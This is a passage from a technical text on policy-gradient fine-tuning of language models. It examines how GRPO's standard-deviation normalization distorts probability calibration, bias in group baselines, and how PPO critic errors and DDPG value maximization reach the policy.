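When rewards are 1 for right and 0 for wrong, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation only changes how much each prompt counts. But the division does harm when the model has to state a probability for an event that depends partly on chance.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) studied this case in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. For each question, their models output a probability that the answer was yes, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability they had given to the actual outcome. This reward is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning its expected value is highest when the model outputs the true probability. A method that maximizes expected reward should therefore produce well-calibrated forecasts.

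Their first experiment used 10,000 synthetic questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of yes answers. The "language model" was a small table that produced a single token, a probability from 0.01 to 0.99. In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, predicted whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. The answers came from a laboratory screen, and the test covered genes the model had not seen in training.

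The table shows the expected calibration error. To compute it, Bereket and Leskovec sorted the predictions into ten bins and averaged the gap between the mean prediction and the actual frequency of yes in each bin, weighted by the bin's size. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

| Training method | Synthetic data | Gene data |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
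| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

On the synthetic data, GRPO pushed the predicted probability to the lowest available value for every category with a true rate below one half, and to the highest for every category above one half. Its accuracy at a 50% cut-off still matched that of the other methods (75%), so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the problem. The gene result for GRPO comes from late in training, after its reward on validation data had begun to fall, so stopping earlier might have given a less extreme model.

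A group of two forecasts shows what goes wrong. Suppose the true probability is 0.7, and the model states 0.7 in one answer and 0.8 in the other. If the event happens, the forecast of 0.8 earns 0.134 more. If it doesn't, 0.8 earns 0.405 less. On average 0.8 does worse, by 0.028:

0.7 × 0.134 − 0.3 × 0.405 = −0.028

But in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns any difference in reward, large or small, into advantages of +1 and −1. The forecast of 0.8 gets +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%, for an average advantage of +0.4. The large penalty for being confidently wrong discourages overconfidence, but the division shrinks it to the size of the small reward for being confidently right. Without the division, the penalty stays large and the forecast of 0.7 has the higher average advantage.

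The error also reinforces itself. Suppose the model's forecasts cluster tightly around m, while the true probability is p. For any smooth proper scoring rule, the rewards in the group are more spread out when the less expected outcome occurs, and the ratio of the two spreads depends only on m. A short calculation then shows that GRPO trains the model towards a forecast with odds of

p/(1−p) × m/(1−m)

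When p = 0.7, training pushes a model that correctly outputs 0.70 towards 0.84. Once it outputs 0.84, the target becomes 0.93, and then 0.97. The target stops moving only at the edge of the permitted range, where Bereket and Leskovec's synthetic forecasts ended up.

Like the bias of Q-learning, the effect needs noise, here in the outcomes, and its result feeds back into the next target. However, nothing selects the highest of several estimates, so a double estimator wouldn't help. The distortion also persists however many answers the group contains.

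### The division in forecasting agents

Language models trained to forecast real events show the same pattern. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on yes/no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. Extreme forecasts can be right, but the standard GRPO version sometimes gave a probability of exactly 0 to events that were merely unlikely. However, some answers from the version without the division switched between English and Chinese or broke down into fragments.

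Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, tested an agent that searches a news archive, reads articles and then assigns probabilities to several possible outcomes. They trained it with two rewards, each with and without the division, and measured the Brier score, a squared error on which lower is better and 2 is the worst possible. With the logarithmic reward, the score was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. With the Brier score itself as the reward, the figures were 0.763 and 0.673, but part of that gap came from invalid forecasts, each of which counted as a 2. The agent trained with the division gave 121 invalid forecasts out of 3,188, against 3 for the other. Leaving those out reduces the gap from 0.09 to about 0.04. The agents did not differ significantly in how often their top choice was right in either comparison.

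Ye and colleagues also proved that with more than two outcomes, the distortion need not be overconfidence. In large groups, GRPO in effect divides the true probability of each outcome by the spread of rewards when that outcome occurs. Depending on those spreads, this can sharpen the forecast, flatten it or move probability from one outcome to another. In their experiments, GRPO made forecasts too sharp.

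One argument for keeping the division is that it can speed up convergence. Ge, Liang and Yin (2026) prove this under mild conditions in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* and show that the division acts as an adaptive step size. In their tests at the 7-billion-parameter scale, however, the normalization schemes were statistically indistinguishable. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) likewise reports little change in accuracy on school mathematics for a model with about a billion parameters. The standard method scored 52.6%, while two runs without the division or length normalization scored 52.9% and 54.4%.

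Whether the division does harm depends more on the reward than on the size of the model. According to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), it has little effect when rewards are sparse and free of noise, but does harm when they are noisy and close together. If scoring error makes the scores of four equally good answers differ by a hundredth of a point, the division gives them advantages as large as if they differed by a whole point. Dropping it therefore seems to do little harm on mathematics and to help where the model must express uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that dropping it raised Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score for faithfully expressed uncertainty by 0.06 on average.

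### Groups with mixed outcomes

The model learns only from groups with mixed outcomes, because a group with identical rewards contributes nothing. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average reward in those mixed groups is a biased estimate of the model's success rate.

Suppose a model solves a hard problem 10% of the time and GRPO samples eight answers. In 43% of groups, every answer is wrong and the group drops out. In the mixed groups, the average share of correct answers is 17.6%, so the baseline is too high and the advantages are too low. Whenever the success rate is below one in eight, every mixed group of eight sets the baseline too high, because it contains at least one success.

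The table gives the advantages for this example before any division by the standard deviation.

| | True advantage | Average in mixed groups | Average over all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| A wrong answer | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.09 |

A rare success on a hard problem gets too little credit, whereas in Q-learning a lucky success inflates the estimate. On easy problems the error is reversed, and a rare failure gets too small a penalty. If the model succeeds 90% of the time, the estimated advantage of a failure averages −0.79, but its true advantage is −0.90.

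"Biased" in the title can mislead, because the error appears only when mixed groups are considered alone. Yang, Chen and colleagues themselves point out that the estimate is unbiased over all groups. Each value in the table's last column is exactly seven eighths of the value in the first, a harmless shrinkage that GRPO's group mean always causes with eight answers. The groups that drop out contribute nothing to the gradient, so ignoring them doesn't change its expected direction.

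Dividing by the standard deviation makes the shortfall larger. In the same example, a correct answer receives an average advantage of about 2.1, instead of the 3.0 it would get from the exact mean and standard deviation. For right-or-wrong rewards, this still changes only the weight of the prompt, not which of its answers training favours.

As a remedy, Yang, Chen and colleagues reweight the advantages using a running estimate of the model's success rate, which gives successes on hard prompts more weight. This raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7%, and its accuracy on the hardest problems of one benchmark by 3.4 percentage points. The result suggests that hard prompts deserve more weight than GRPO gives them. It is weaker evidence that a biased estimate was the problem, since the extra weight could help even if every advantage were exact.

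Like maximization bias, this error depends on noise and on using the same data twice, because the same rewards decide whether a group counts and set its baseline. But it involves no maximum, and GRPO discards the baseline after the batch, so the error doesn't compound.

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raise a related complaint in *CoRPO*. In about half of all groups, the average reward falls below the model's true average by chance, which makes every answer look better than it is, while in the rest every answer looks worse. The errors cancel on average, but Garg and colleagues argue that overestimates do more harm than underestimates because they make the model settle too soon on what it already does.

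Their other concern is graded rewards. If a judge gives four failed answers scores of −2, −2, −2 and −1, the group mean is −1.75, and the last answer gets an advantage of +0.75 although it is wrong. This advantage reflects a real difference in score, not luck or estimation error. Their method prevents this by never letting the baseline fall below the score of a minimally correct answer. Although it does this with a max, the effect is to make training more pessimistic, because raising the baseline lowers the advantages.

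### A batch that grades its own update

If a developer takes one gradient step and then uses the same batch to estimate how much the policy has improved, the estimate will be too high on average. A short derivation gives the size of the error.

Let g be the true gradient of the expected reward J, and let ĝ be the batch's unbiased estimate of it. A step of size η changes the weights from θ to θ + ηĝ. To first order, the true improvement is

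J(θ + ηĝ) − J(θ) ≈ η g·ĝ

which averages η‖g‖², because ĝ equals g on average.

The batch can also estimate the improvement, by reweighting its answers according to their new probabilities. The gradient of this estimate is ĝ itself, so the apparent improvement is

η ĝ·ĝ = η‖ĝ‖²

which averages η(‖g‖² + Var(ĝ)), where Var(ĝ) is the variance of the gradient summed over all the weights. The batch therefore overstates the improvement by

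η Var(ĝ)

on average. The chance errors in ĝ help choose the direction of the step, and the same errors then make that direction look good. This is the third of the conditions for maximization bias: the same estimate both chooses and values.

In the earlier batch, four equally likely actions, each with a true value of zero, had returns of +1.2, −0.3, +0.4 and −0.9. With the batch average of 0.1 as the baseline, the gradient for the four actions' log-probability parameters is (0.275, −0.1, 0.075, −0.25), and its squared length is 0.154. After a step with η = 1, the policy's average return, estimated from the same batch, rises from 0.10 to about 0.25, although its true value is still zero.

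A single step moves the policy only slightly towards the luckiest action, but repeated steps on the same batch keep moving it that way. After five steps, the policy picks the first action 70% of the time, and its average return, estimated from the batch, is 0.83. In the limit, the policy picks only that action and the estimate reaches 1.2, the highest of the four returns. Unlimited training on one batch thus computes the same maximum over noisy values as Q-learning, and over many such batches the overstatement averages 1.03, as it did for Q-learning.

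This is one reason PPO and GRPO clip their updates. With a typical limit of 1.2 on the ratio of new to old probability, clipping removes the incentive to raise the first action's probability once it passes 0.30, although a single large step can still overshoot that value.

A fresh batch has errors unrelated to those that shaped the step, so its estimate of the improvement is correct on average. In the example, the average estimate would be zero. The fresh batch would not move the policy back to equal probabilities, because the actions are equally good. If the favoured action were worse than the others, the new gradient would on average point away from it.

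The overstatement is also larger than the harm done by the noise, at least for small steps. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, cite a standard bound on the expected true improvement:

E[J(θ + ηĝ)] − J(θ) ≥ (η − Lη²/2)‖g‖² − (Lη²/2) Var(ĝ)

Here L limits how quickly the gradient can change as the weights change. Halving the step size halves the overstatement but cuts the bound's penalty for noise to a quarter. A batch can therefore make an update look much better than it was, even when the update did little damage.

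Measurements suggest that moderate reuse of data is safe. When Bereket and Leskovec went from one gradient step per batch to ten on synthetic data, the calibration error rose only from 0.002 to 0.004 for RLOO and from 0.005 to 0.008 for PPO. They also trained for 16 passes over the gene data, and every method except GRPO with the division stayed well calibrated on new genes.

Turtel and colleagues, by contrast, showed their model each question only once, because repeating questions made it overfit severely by learning how those particular events had turned out. Sampling new answers to the same questions doesn't prevent this, because the outcomes stay the same. If an unlikely event occurred, the same chance outcome determines the reward for every new forecast of it. The defence is to test on new questions, as both teams did.

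### Early commitment

Fresh samples can correct a policy's mistake only if they still include the alternatives. An action that does well early gets sampled more often and so has more chances to be reinforced, while the policy may almost stop sampling a better one.

Chung and colleagues showed this in a task where one action always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. They used the natural policy gradient, a variant that makes larger updates for rarely chosen actions, and a baseline of −1. Since both rewards exceed the baseline, the policy becomes more likely to repeat whichever action it just took, even when the reward was 0. They did 100 runs at each of three step sizes, and 5%, 14% and 22% of runs got stuck on the worse action, from the smallest step size to the largest. The rewards had no noise, so the only luck was in which actions the policy sampled.

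The baseline doesn't change the average gradient, but it strongly affects individual runs. A low baseline makes the policy commit to its early choices, while a high one moves it away from them, because most rewards fall below the baseline and the actions that earned them become less likely. Chung and colleagues constructed a three-action task in which the baseline that minimizes variance can lead to the wrong action, while a different baseline with higher variance always leads to the right one. An overestimate in the baseline can therefore protect against early commitment, whereas an overestimate in a Q-learning target makes the agent more likely to choose the overrated action.

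In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) worked out how quickly a policy can commit to one action before it risks never trying another. They suppose that the policy samples the same action at every step and ask how quickly that action's probability approaches 1. If the chance of trying something else is 1/(t+1) at step t, the probability of trying nothing else in T steps is 1/(T+1), which shrinks to zero as T grows. If that chance starts at one half and halves at every step, there is a 29% probability that the policy never tries anything else, however long training lasts.

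The ordinary policy gradient converges to the best action, though possibly very slowly, while the natural policy gradient can settle permanently on a worse one. Mei and colleagues note that PPO is often interpreted as a form of natural policy gradient, and offer this as a reason training results depend so much on the random seed. Their proofs assume small tables of actions and noiseless rewards, so they don't establish how often a language model would get stuck.

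*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) extends the analysis to noisy rewards, where a lucky reward for a bad action can move the policy in the wrong direction. With the true state value as the baseline and a suitable learning rate, the natural policy gradient still finds the best action with probability 1. The baseline works by making the updates less aggressive rather than by bounding their variance. But the proof sets the learning rate using the actions' true values, which a developer doesn't know.

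Early commitment to an action depends on chance, in the rewards or in the sampling, and it reinforces itself because the current policy determines what data is collected next. It does not require an inflated value estimate. A policy can get stuck on a worse action even when the value estimate for that action is exact, because it has stopped trying the better one. The remedies therefore keep the policy trying alternatives, for example by adding a bonus for varied behaviour or by sampling from a broader policy and correcting for the difference.

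Language models trained on mathematics become more confident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, rewarding only correctness. On a set of competition problems, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Their measure of overconfidence, which counts only the cases where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards is unlikely to be the cause, because with right-or-wrong rewards it only changes how much weight each prompt gets.

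Ma and colleagues attribute the collapse onto one answer to the objective itself, arguing that the expected reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on a single correct answer. But spreading the probability over several correct answers gives the same expected reward, so the objective allows the collapse without requiring it. The model may collapse because it commits early to whichever correct answer it happened to sample first. Comparing runs from the same starting model with different random seeds would help to test this. If the explanation is right, the runs should become confident in different answers to the same problem.

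## Critics used as a baseline in PPO

GRPO and RLOO compute a new baseline for every prompt and discard it after the batch. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) instead learns its baseline with a second model, the critic, which estimates the value of every partial answer and keeps its weights from one batch to the next. An error in the critic can therefore persist, and at some settings it changes which actions the policy favours. So a learned baseline could introduce a bias similar to Q-learning's, even though PPO takes no maximum over values.

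### What the critic learns

The critic is an additional copy of the language model that predicts a value for each token, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. Suppose a finished answer earns R = 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and γ is 1. The value of a partial answer is then the probability that the current policy, continuing from there, ends up with a correct one. In the simplest version, the critic minimizes the squared error

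(V(s_t) − R)²

averaged over all tokens of all answers in the batch. No single outcome is ever 0.3, but if 30% of the continuations succeed, 0.3 is the prediction with the lowest average error.

That 30% is an average over the actions the policy actually takes:

V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a)

A PPO critic estimates the average return under the current policy, while Q-learning uses the value of the best action, max_a Q(s,a). Suppose a policy finds the right next step in a half-finished proof 30% of the time, and that the right step always leads to success while any other leads to failure. The critic should output 0.3, but the Q-learning target is 1. Noise in the action-value estimates also raises their maximum on average, but not their mean.

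Bootstrapping doesn't change what the critic is aiming at. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BRACE*, prove that with exact fitting, repeated training on bootstrapped targets converges to the value of whichever policy produced the data. Errors still travel backwards from state to state, but averaging passes on underestimates as readily as overestimates. (A critic of Q whose output the policy is trained to maximize is a different case, where the policy update itself induces overestimation, as *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) shows.)

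### How critic error reaches the policy

PPO needs an advantage for every token. It usually gets one from Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015):

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_t+1) − V(s_t)

A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_t+1 + (γλ)² δ_t+2 + …

Each δ is the reward at that step plus the change in the critic's forecast. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the sum depends on later rewards rather than on the critic's forecast of them.

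An error in V(s_t) is fairly harmless. It is the same for every action in s_t, so it only adds noise, like any inaccurate baseline. An error in V(s_t+1) is another matter, because the action determines the next state. That value appears twice in the sum, once in δ_t with weight γ and once in δ_t+1 with weight −γλ. What remains is

γ − γλ = γ(1−λ)

Suppose γ = 1 and the critic overestimates the value of the state after a certain action by 0.2. That action's estimated advantage is then 0.2 too high with λ = 0, 0.01 too high with λ = 0.95, and unaffected with λ = 1.

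The middle figure is too reassuring because it assumes that the critic's estimate is wrong for one state and right for all later ones. If the critic overestimates a state because a wrong approach looks plausible, it will probably overestimate every later state in that approach too. At γ = 1, the value of the state k tokens ahead has weight (1−λ)λ^(k−1), and the weights for the next n states add up to 1−λⁿ.

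| λ | Error in the advantage if only the next state is overrated by 0.2 | If each of the next 100 states is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.95 | 0.010 | 0.199 |
| 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

In an answer of several thousand tokens, λ = 0.95 gives almost no protection against a persistent error. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so its reward should have approached 100%. Training was stable with λ = 1 and a modified clipping rule, but lowering λ to 0.99 made it unstable again.

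One common remedy ties λ to the length L of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(αL)

This gives the final reward a weight of about e^(−1/α) in the first token's advantage, however long the answer is. The weight is nearly zero for α = 0.1, 0.14 for α = 0.5 and 0.51 for α = 1.5. At λ = 1 the sum reduces to R − V(s_t), which is REINFORCE with a learned baseline, so errors in the critic cannot change the expected direction of training.

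When the λ of generalized advantage estimation is below 1, PPO pushes the policy towards next states that the critic rates highly. If λ were 0 and the critic's errors never changed, training would in effect take a maximum over those errors, as it does with a reward model whose errors are fixed. If the critic were also trained on bootstrapped targets, the overestimate would enter the target for the previous state, and PPO would have the full maximization bias of Q-learning. Whether this happens in practice depends on how long the critic's errors last.

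### Why overrated states tend to get corrected

Suppose two states both have a true value of 0.5, but the critic estimates one at 0.7 and the other at 0.3. The policy moves towards the first, so the next batches contain more answers that pass through it. About half of those answers fail. If each visit moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the observed outcome, the expected error falls from 0.2 to 0.07 after ten visits and to 0.02 after twenty. The underrated state gets fewer visits, so its error lasts longer. On-policy training thus removes overestimates faster than underestimates, provided the critic learns before the policy has moved too far.

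Including outcomes in the critic's target also matters. Many implementations train the critic towards A_t + V(s_t), computed with the same λ as the policy's advantage. When λ is below 1, this target contains the critic's own earlier predictions. Qi and colleagues tracked explained variance, which equals 1 when predictions match their targets perfectly. With λ = 0.99, it quickly rose to nearly 1 because the critic was matching a target made largely of its own output, but the policy's training remained unstable. Training the critic on the observed reward alone, and keeping λ = 0.99 only for the policy, made the reward more stable and learning faster. With this change, an inflated value estimate does not directly raise the target for the preceding state.

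The critic's target moves whenever the policy does, so the critic is usually somewhat behind. Zhao and colleagues studied this in asynchronous training, where some machines write answers with an older policy μ while others already update the newer policy π. The critic learns the older policy's value, and with λ = 1 the new policy's average advantage in a state is no longer zero but

V^π(s) − V^μ(s)

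A critic that lags behind the policy underestimates the value of states where the policy has improved. For example, if the policy's success rate from a state has risen from 40% to 50% and the critic still outputs 40%, the average advantage there is +0.1. The critic overestimates value where the policy has got worse, but that is less common when training succeeds. So while the policy is improving, the error from the critic's lag is mostly in the opposite direction to the maximization bias.

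The lag can still do harm. A low baseline encourages the policy to repeat whatever it has just done, as Chung and colleagues showed for early commitment. The gap is also uneven. Zhao and colleagues found it largest near the start of an answer, where the two policies have the most tokens left in which to diverge. Rescaling all advantages in a batch to an average of zero removes only the part of the gap shared across the batch. Zhao and colleagues' correction reweights the critic's target for the first few tokens after each position and relies on the observed reward for the rest. It improved the average score on BrowseComp-Plus, a test for search agents, by a relative 9.8% over the best of several methods that corrected only the policy's side. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) analyzes the same drift in theory and bounds the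 damage in terms of λ and the size of the critic's error.

### What critics get wrong

The theory predicts that the critic has no general tendency to overestimate values. Testing this requires the true value of a partial answer. For language models, a simple but compute-intensive way to estimate it is to have the policy finish the same partial answer many times and count the successes.

*Start Classifying* (2026) compared critics' predictions with the success rate over 256 continuations of each partial answer. The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO at λ = 1, and the problems came from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The standard critic, trained on squared error, overestimated the partial answers that were likely to fail and underestimated those that were likely to succeed. Sorting by a noisy measure of the true value could create this pattern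 artificially, but with 256 continuations the standard error is at most about 0.03, too small to matter much here. Maximization bias would raise estimates, so it does not explain why the critic underestimated the partial answers that were likely to succeed.

Compression can still produce an average overestimate on a hard test, where most partial answers are heading for failure. There are signs of this in the same data. Late in training, at step 300, the average advantage on the 2024 AIME was +0.227 for correct answers and −0.597 for wrong ones, a ratio of 2.63 between the size of the penalty and the size of the reward. At step 30 the ratio had been 0.134. *Start Classifying* treats a ratio near 1 as the ideal, but that holds only if half the answers are correct. If a fraction p of the answers is correct and the critic is right on average, the advantages must cancel:

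p × A_correct = (1−p) × |A_wrong|

The ratio should then be p/(1−p). A ratio of 0.134 corresponds to a success rate of 12%, close to the 10.7% that the model scored before training. A ratio of 2.63 corresponds to 72%, but the PPO-trained model scored only 34%. The analysis leaves out problems on which every answer was right or every answer was wrong, which raises the success rate among the rest, but probably not to 72%. So the critic seems to have become too optimistic on these problems during training. One possible reason is that it learned the general level of its predictions from the training problems, on which the policy may have been doing better by then. Such an error can arise without taking a maximum, and a double estimator wouldn't remove it.

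The paper proposes a *categorical critic*, which outputs a probability for each of 101 small intervals of value instead of a single number. It is trained by classification, with each observed outcome spread over two or three neighbouring intervals. PPO uses the mean of the predicted distribution as its value estimate, so the policy update stays the same. Compared with the standard critic, the categorical critic improved the Brier score by 19.4% and the expected calibration error by 18.4%, and its predictions were much closer to the true values in both the low and high ranges. Average accuracy over five competition benchmarks rose from 15.9% to 18.7%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 38.5% to 48.1%.

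The reason the policy improved is less clear. According to *Start Classifying*, a standard critic that overrates a likely failure gives too little credit to the rare success. If the true value is 0.1 and the critic outputs 0.4, a success gets an advantage of 0.6 instead of 0.9. But a failure also gets −0.4 instead of −0.1, and at λ = 1 the two changes cancel in the expected gradient. Any benefit must then come from lower noise, or from how that noise interacts with clipping and small batches. Classification alone is not enough either, since a critic with only two classes, success and failure, averaged 15.5%, slightly below the standard critic.

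Two other studies looked at how the estimate changes within a single answer. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found that the true chance of success often jumps between one step of reasoning and the next while the critic's estimate hardly moves. They trace this partly to the loss. All T tokens of an answer share the same target R, and for predictions v_t with mean v̄,

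(1/T) Σ (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (v_t − v̄)²

The last term penalizes any variation within the answer. This penalty can't be the whole explanation, because the true values still minimize the squared error over enough different answers. It matters when training is limited. In a small maze game, Li and colleagues found that the estimates became flatter as the maze grew and the training set-up stayed the same. Applying the loss to only three well-separated tokens per answer reduced the squared error of the estimates by 11% to 36%, depending on the position in the answer.

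*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the critic correctly predicts if the value rises or falls between neighbouring points in an answer. The paper estimated the true value at nine points in each answer, using 128 continuations from each point. The standard critic got the direction right 50.3% of the time early in training, which is about chance, and 45.9% of the time by the end. In one answer, the model went from a correct step to the false claim that an equation had only one solution. Its chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.036.

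Some of the true changes are so small that 128 continuations aren't enough to determine their direction, which pulls any critic's score towards 50%. But in a separate test with a fixed policy, excluding changes smaller than their measurement noise raised the standard critic's score only to 51.2%.

Wang and colleagues built a critic that adds up a small change in the log-odds of success at each token. It scored 53.9% in the fixed-policy test, still not much above chance, but using it raised PPO's average on mathematics benchmarks from 37.5% to 45.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model. A critic that tracks an answer's progress this poorly can still be a useful baseline at λ = 1, but it gives poor guidance at λ = 0, where the change in its estimate is the entire advantage of every token except the last.

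These findings provide little evidence about the confidence a model expresses in words. For instance, the forecasts of Bereket and Leskovec's PPO-trained models stayed well calibrated.

### When bootstrapping pays

Despite these inaccuracies, people set λ below 1 because even a mediocre critic can reduce noise in the gradient. A single final reward gives little information about which of several thousand tokens mattered. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off between critic error and gradient noise in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They compared PPO with GRPO under the same policy objective and varied the batch size, the length of the task and the amount of bootstrapping.

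Their analysis asks how closely a batch's gradient points in the direction of the true policy gradient, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them (1 means the same direction). For a batch of B answers, the expected cosine is roughly

c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here c is the cosine between the method's average gradient and the true gradient, and ν measures how noisy a single answer's gradient is relative to that average. Larger batches shrink ν/B but can't raise the result above c, so more data can't correct a bias that turns the average gradient away from the true one.

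In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, GRPO's noise scale at a length of 200 steps was about 4,000, and its c is 1 without the division by the standard deviation. A hypothetical critic-based method with a noise scale of 1,000 and c = 0.8 would do better with 64 episodes per batch, reaching 0.20 against GRPO's 0.12. With 65,536 episodes, GRPO would do better, reaching 0.97 against 0.79. The two methods would be equal at about 4,400 episodes per batch.

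The table shows the batch sizes at and above which GRPO led or tied. All PPO runs used the length-dependent λ, so a smaller α means more bootstrapping.

| Task | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 steps | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 steps | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 steps | GRPO leads from 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 |
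| HalfCheetah, 5 steps | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 steps | GRPO leads from 4,096 | Tie at 16,384 | PPO still leads at 16,384 |
| HalfCheetah, 200 steps | No PPO lead from 256, tie at 65,536 | PPO still leads at 65,536 | PPO still leads at 65,536 |
| Mathematics (3B model) | GRPO leads from 1,024 | No PPO lead from 1,024 | No PPO lead from 256 |
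| Terminal tasks (4B model) | Not tested | Tie at 2,048 | Tie at 2,048 |

With language models, the critic helped when batches were small. In mathematics, the best PPO version led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points at batch sizes of 4 and 16. On terminal tasks, where an agent works through up to 64 turns of shell commands, PPO led by as much as 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512. The PPO version with the heaviest bootstrapping was the first to lose its advantage as batches grew, as a ceiling on c would predict. In HalfCheetah, where Wei and colleagues could measure c directly, it was lower for every PPO version than for GRPO, and under heavy bootstrapping it fell further during training.

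In the control tasks, the critic seems to have contributed mainly as a baseline. PPO with λ = 1 scored within 0.004 of PPO with α = 1.5 at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Computing time also affects the comparison between PPO and GRPO. On terminal tasks, PPO with 128 answers per batch matched GRPO with 512 while using about a quarter of the computing time (91 GPU-hours against 342). At 2,048 answers per batch, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computing time.

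These results probably overstate how well critics usually work, because the critics in the study received information that the policy didn't have, such as the reference solution or the tests that would grade the task. The terminal results also come from a single training run per setting. The bias that Wei and colleagues measured is an error in the gradient's direction, which a critic can cause by estimating too low after good actions as well as too high after bad ones. The ceiling is therefore evidence that critic error influences the policy, but not that the error is optimistic.

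### Starting values and interrupted episodes

A critic is least reliable at the start of training, before it has been trained on any outcomes. The standard design adds a linear output layer that can produce any number, even though a success probability must lie between 0 and 1. In the λ = 0.99 experiment, Qi and colleagues found predictions outside this range, and keeping the predictions within it made training stable.

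*Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in an agent that operates smartphone apps, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO on eight tasks. When the critic started from random weights and the policy began learning at once, the policy collapsed immediately. Training the critic alone for the first 30 steps prevented this. A simpler fix was to start the critic with a prediction of 0.1 for every state, a plausible guess because the tasks had low but non-zero initial success rates. This version learned faster because the policy didn't have to wait for the critic.

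Beechey and colleagues also had to decide what to do when a crash or a lost connection cut an episode short. In theory, the critic's estimate of the last state's value should replace the missing future reward. They compared this with setting the future reward to zero, as if the task had failed. Using zero led to faster learning and a higher final success rate, and they suggest that a predictable pessimistic error may be safer than an unreliable estimate.

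The result is consistent with a critic that overestimates the value of unfinished episodes, but it doesn't prove that the critic does so. The critic's estimates could also be noisy but right on average, and on tasks that the agent seldom completes, zero may be closer to the true value than a noisy estimate. Running the interrupted episodes to the end from the states where they stopped would distinguish the two explanations, because the outcomes could be compared with the critic's predictions.

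## Critics that a policy is trained to maximize

In PPO, the critic mainly supplies a baseline, and observed rewards determine which actions become more likely. Some other policy-gradient methods train the policy to maximize the critic's estimate. This moves the policy towards actions whose value the critic overestimates, so the maximization bias can return even though no formula contains a max.

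### Moving uphill on a learned Q

The clearest case comes from robot control, where an action is a set of continuous numbers, such as the torques on a robot's joints. Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), published in 2015, trains two networks. The critic Q_θ(s,a) estimates the action value, and the policy π_φ outputs a single action for each state. Since actions are continuous, the critic has a slope: a little more torque raises or lowers its estimate. DDPG changes the policy's weights φ in the direction that raises it:

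∇_φ J = E[ ∇_a Q_θ(s,a) ∇_φ π_φ(s) ], evaluated at a = π_φ(s)

Meanwhile the critic learns from the target

y = r + γ Q_θ′(s′, π_φ′(s′))

where θ′ and φ′ are slowly updated copies of the two networks. Q-learning has max_a′ Q(s′,a′) in that place. DDPG has the policy's own action, but training keeps pushing this action towards a peak of the critic.

Suppose an action is a single number a with true value −a², so the best action is 0, with value 0. The critic estimates the value as −a² + ea, where e is a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For any fixed action, this estimate is correct on average. A gradient step of size 0.1 from a = 0 moves the policy to 0.1e, where the critic's estimate averages +0.09 and the true value averages −0.01. If the policy moves all the way to the critic's maximum at e/2, the averages become +0.25 and −0.25. The gap after the first step, 0.1, is the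 step size times the variance of the slope. The same formula gives the gap when an update is evaluated on the batch used to compute it.

Scott Fujimoto, Herke van Hoof and David Meger gave the general argument in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*. They compare two small updates of the same policy. One follows the critic's gradient and produces π_approx. The other, which nobody can compute in practice, follows the gradient of the true action value Q^π and produces π_true. Averaged over states,

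E[Q_θ(s, π_approx(s))] ≥ E[Q_θ(s, π_true(s))] ≥ E[Q^π(s, π_true(s))] ≥ E[Q^π(s, π_approx(s))]

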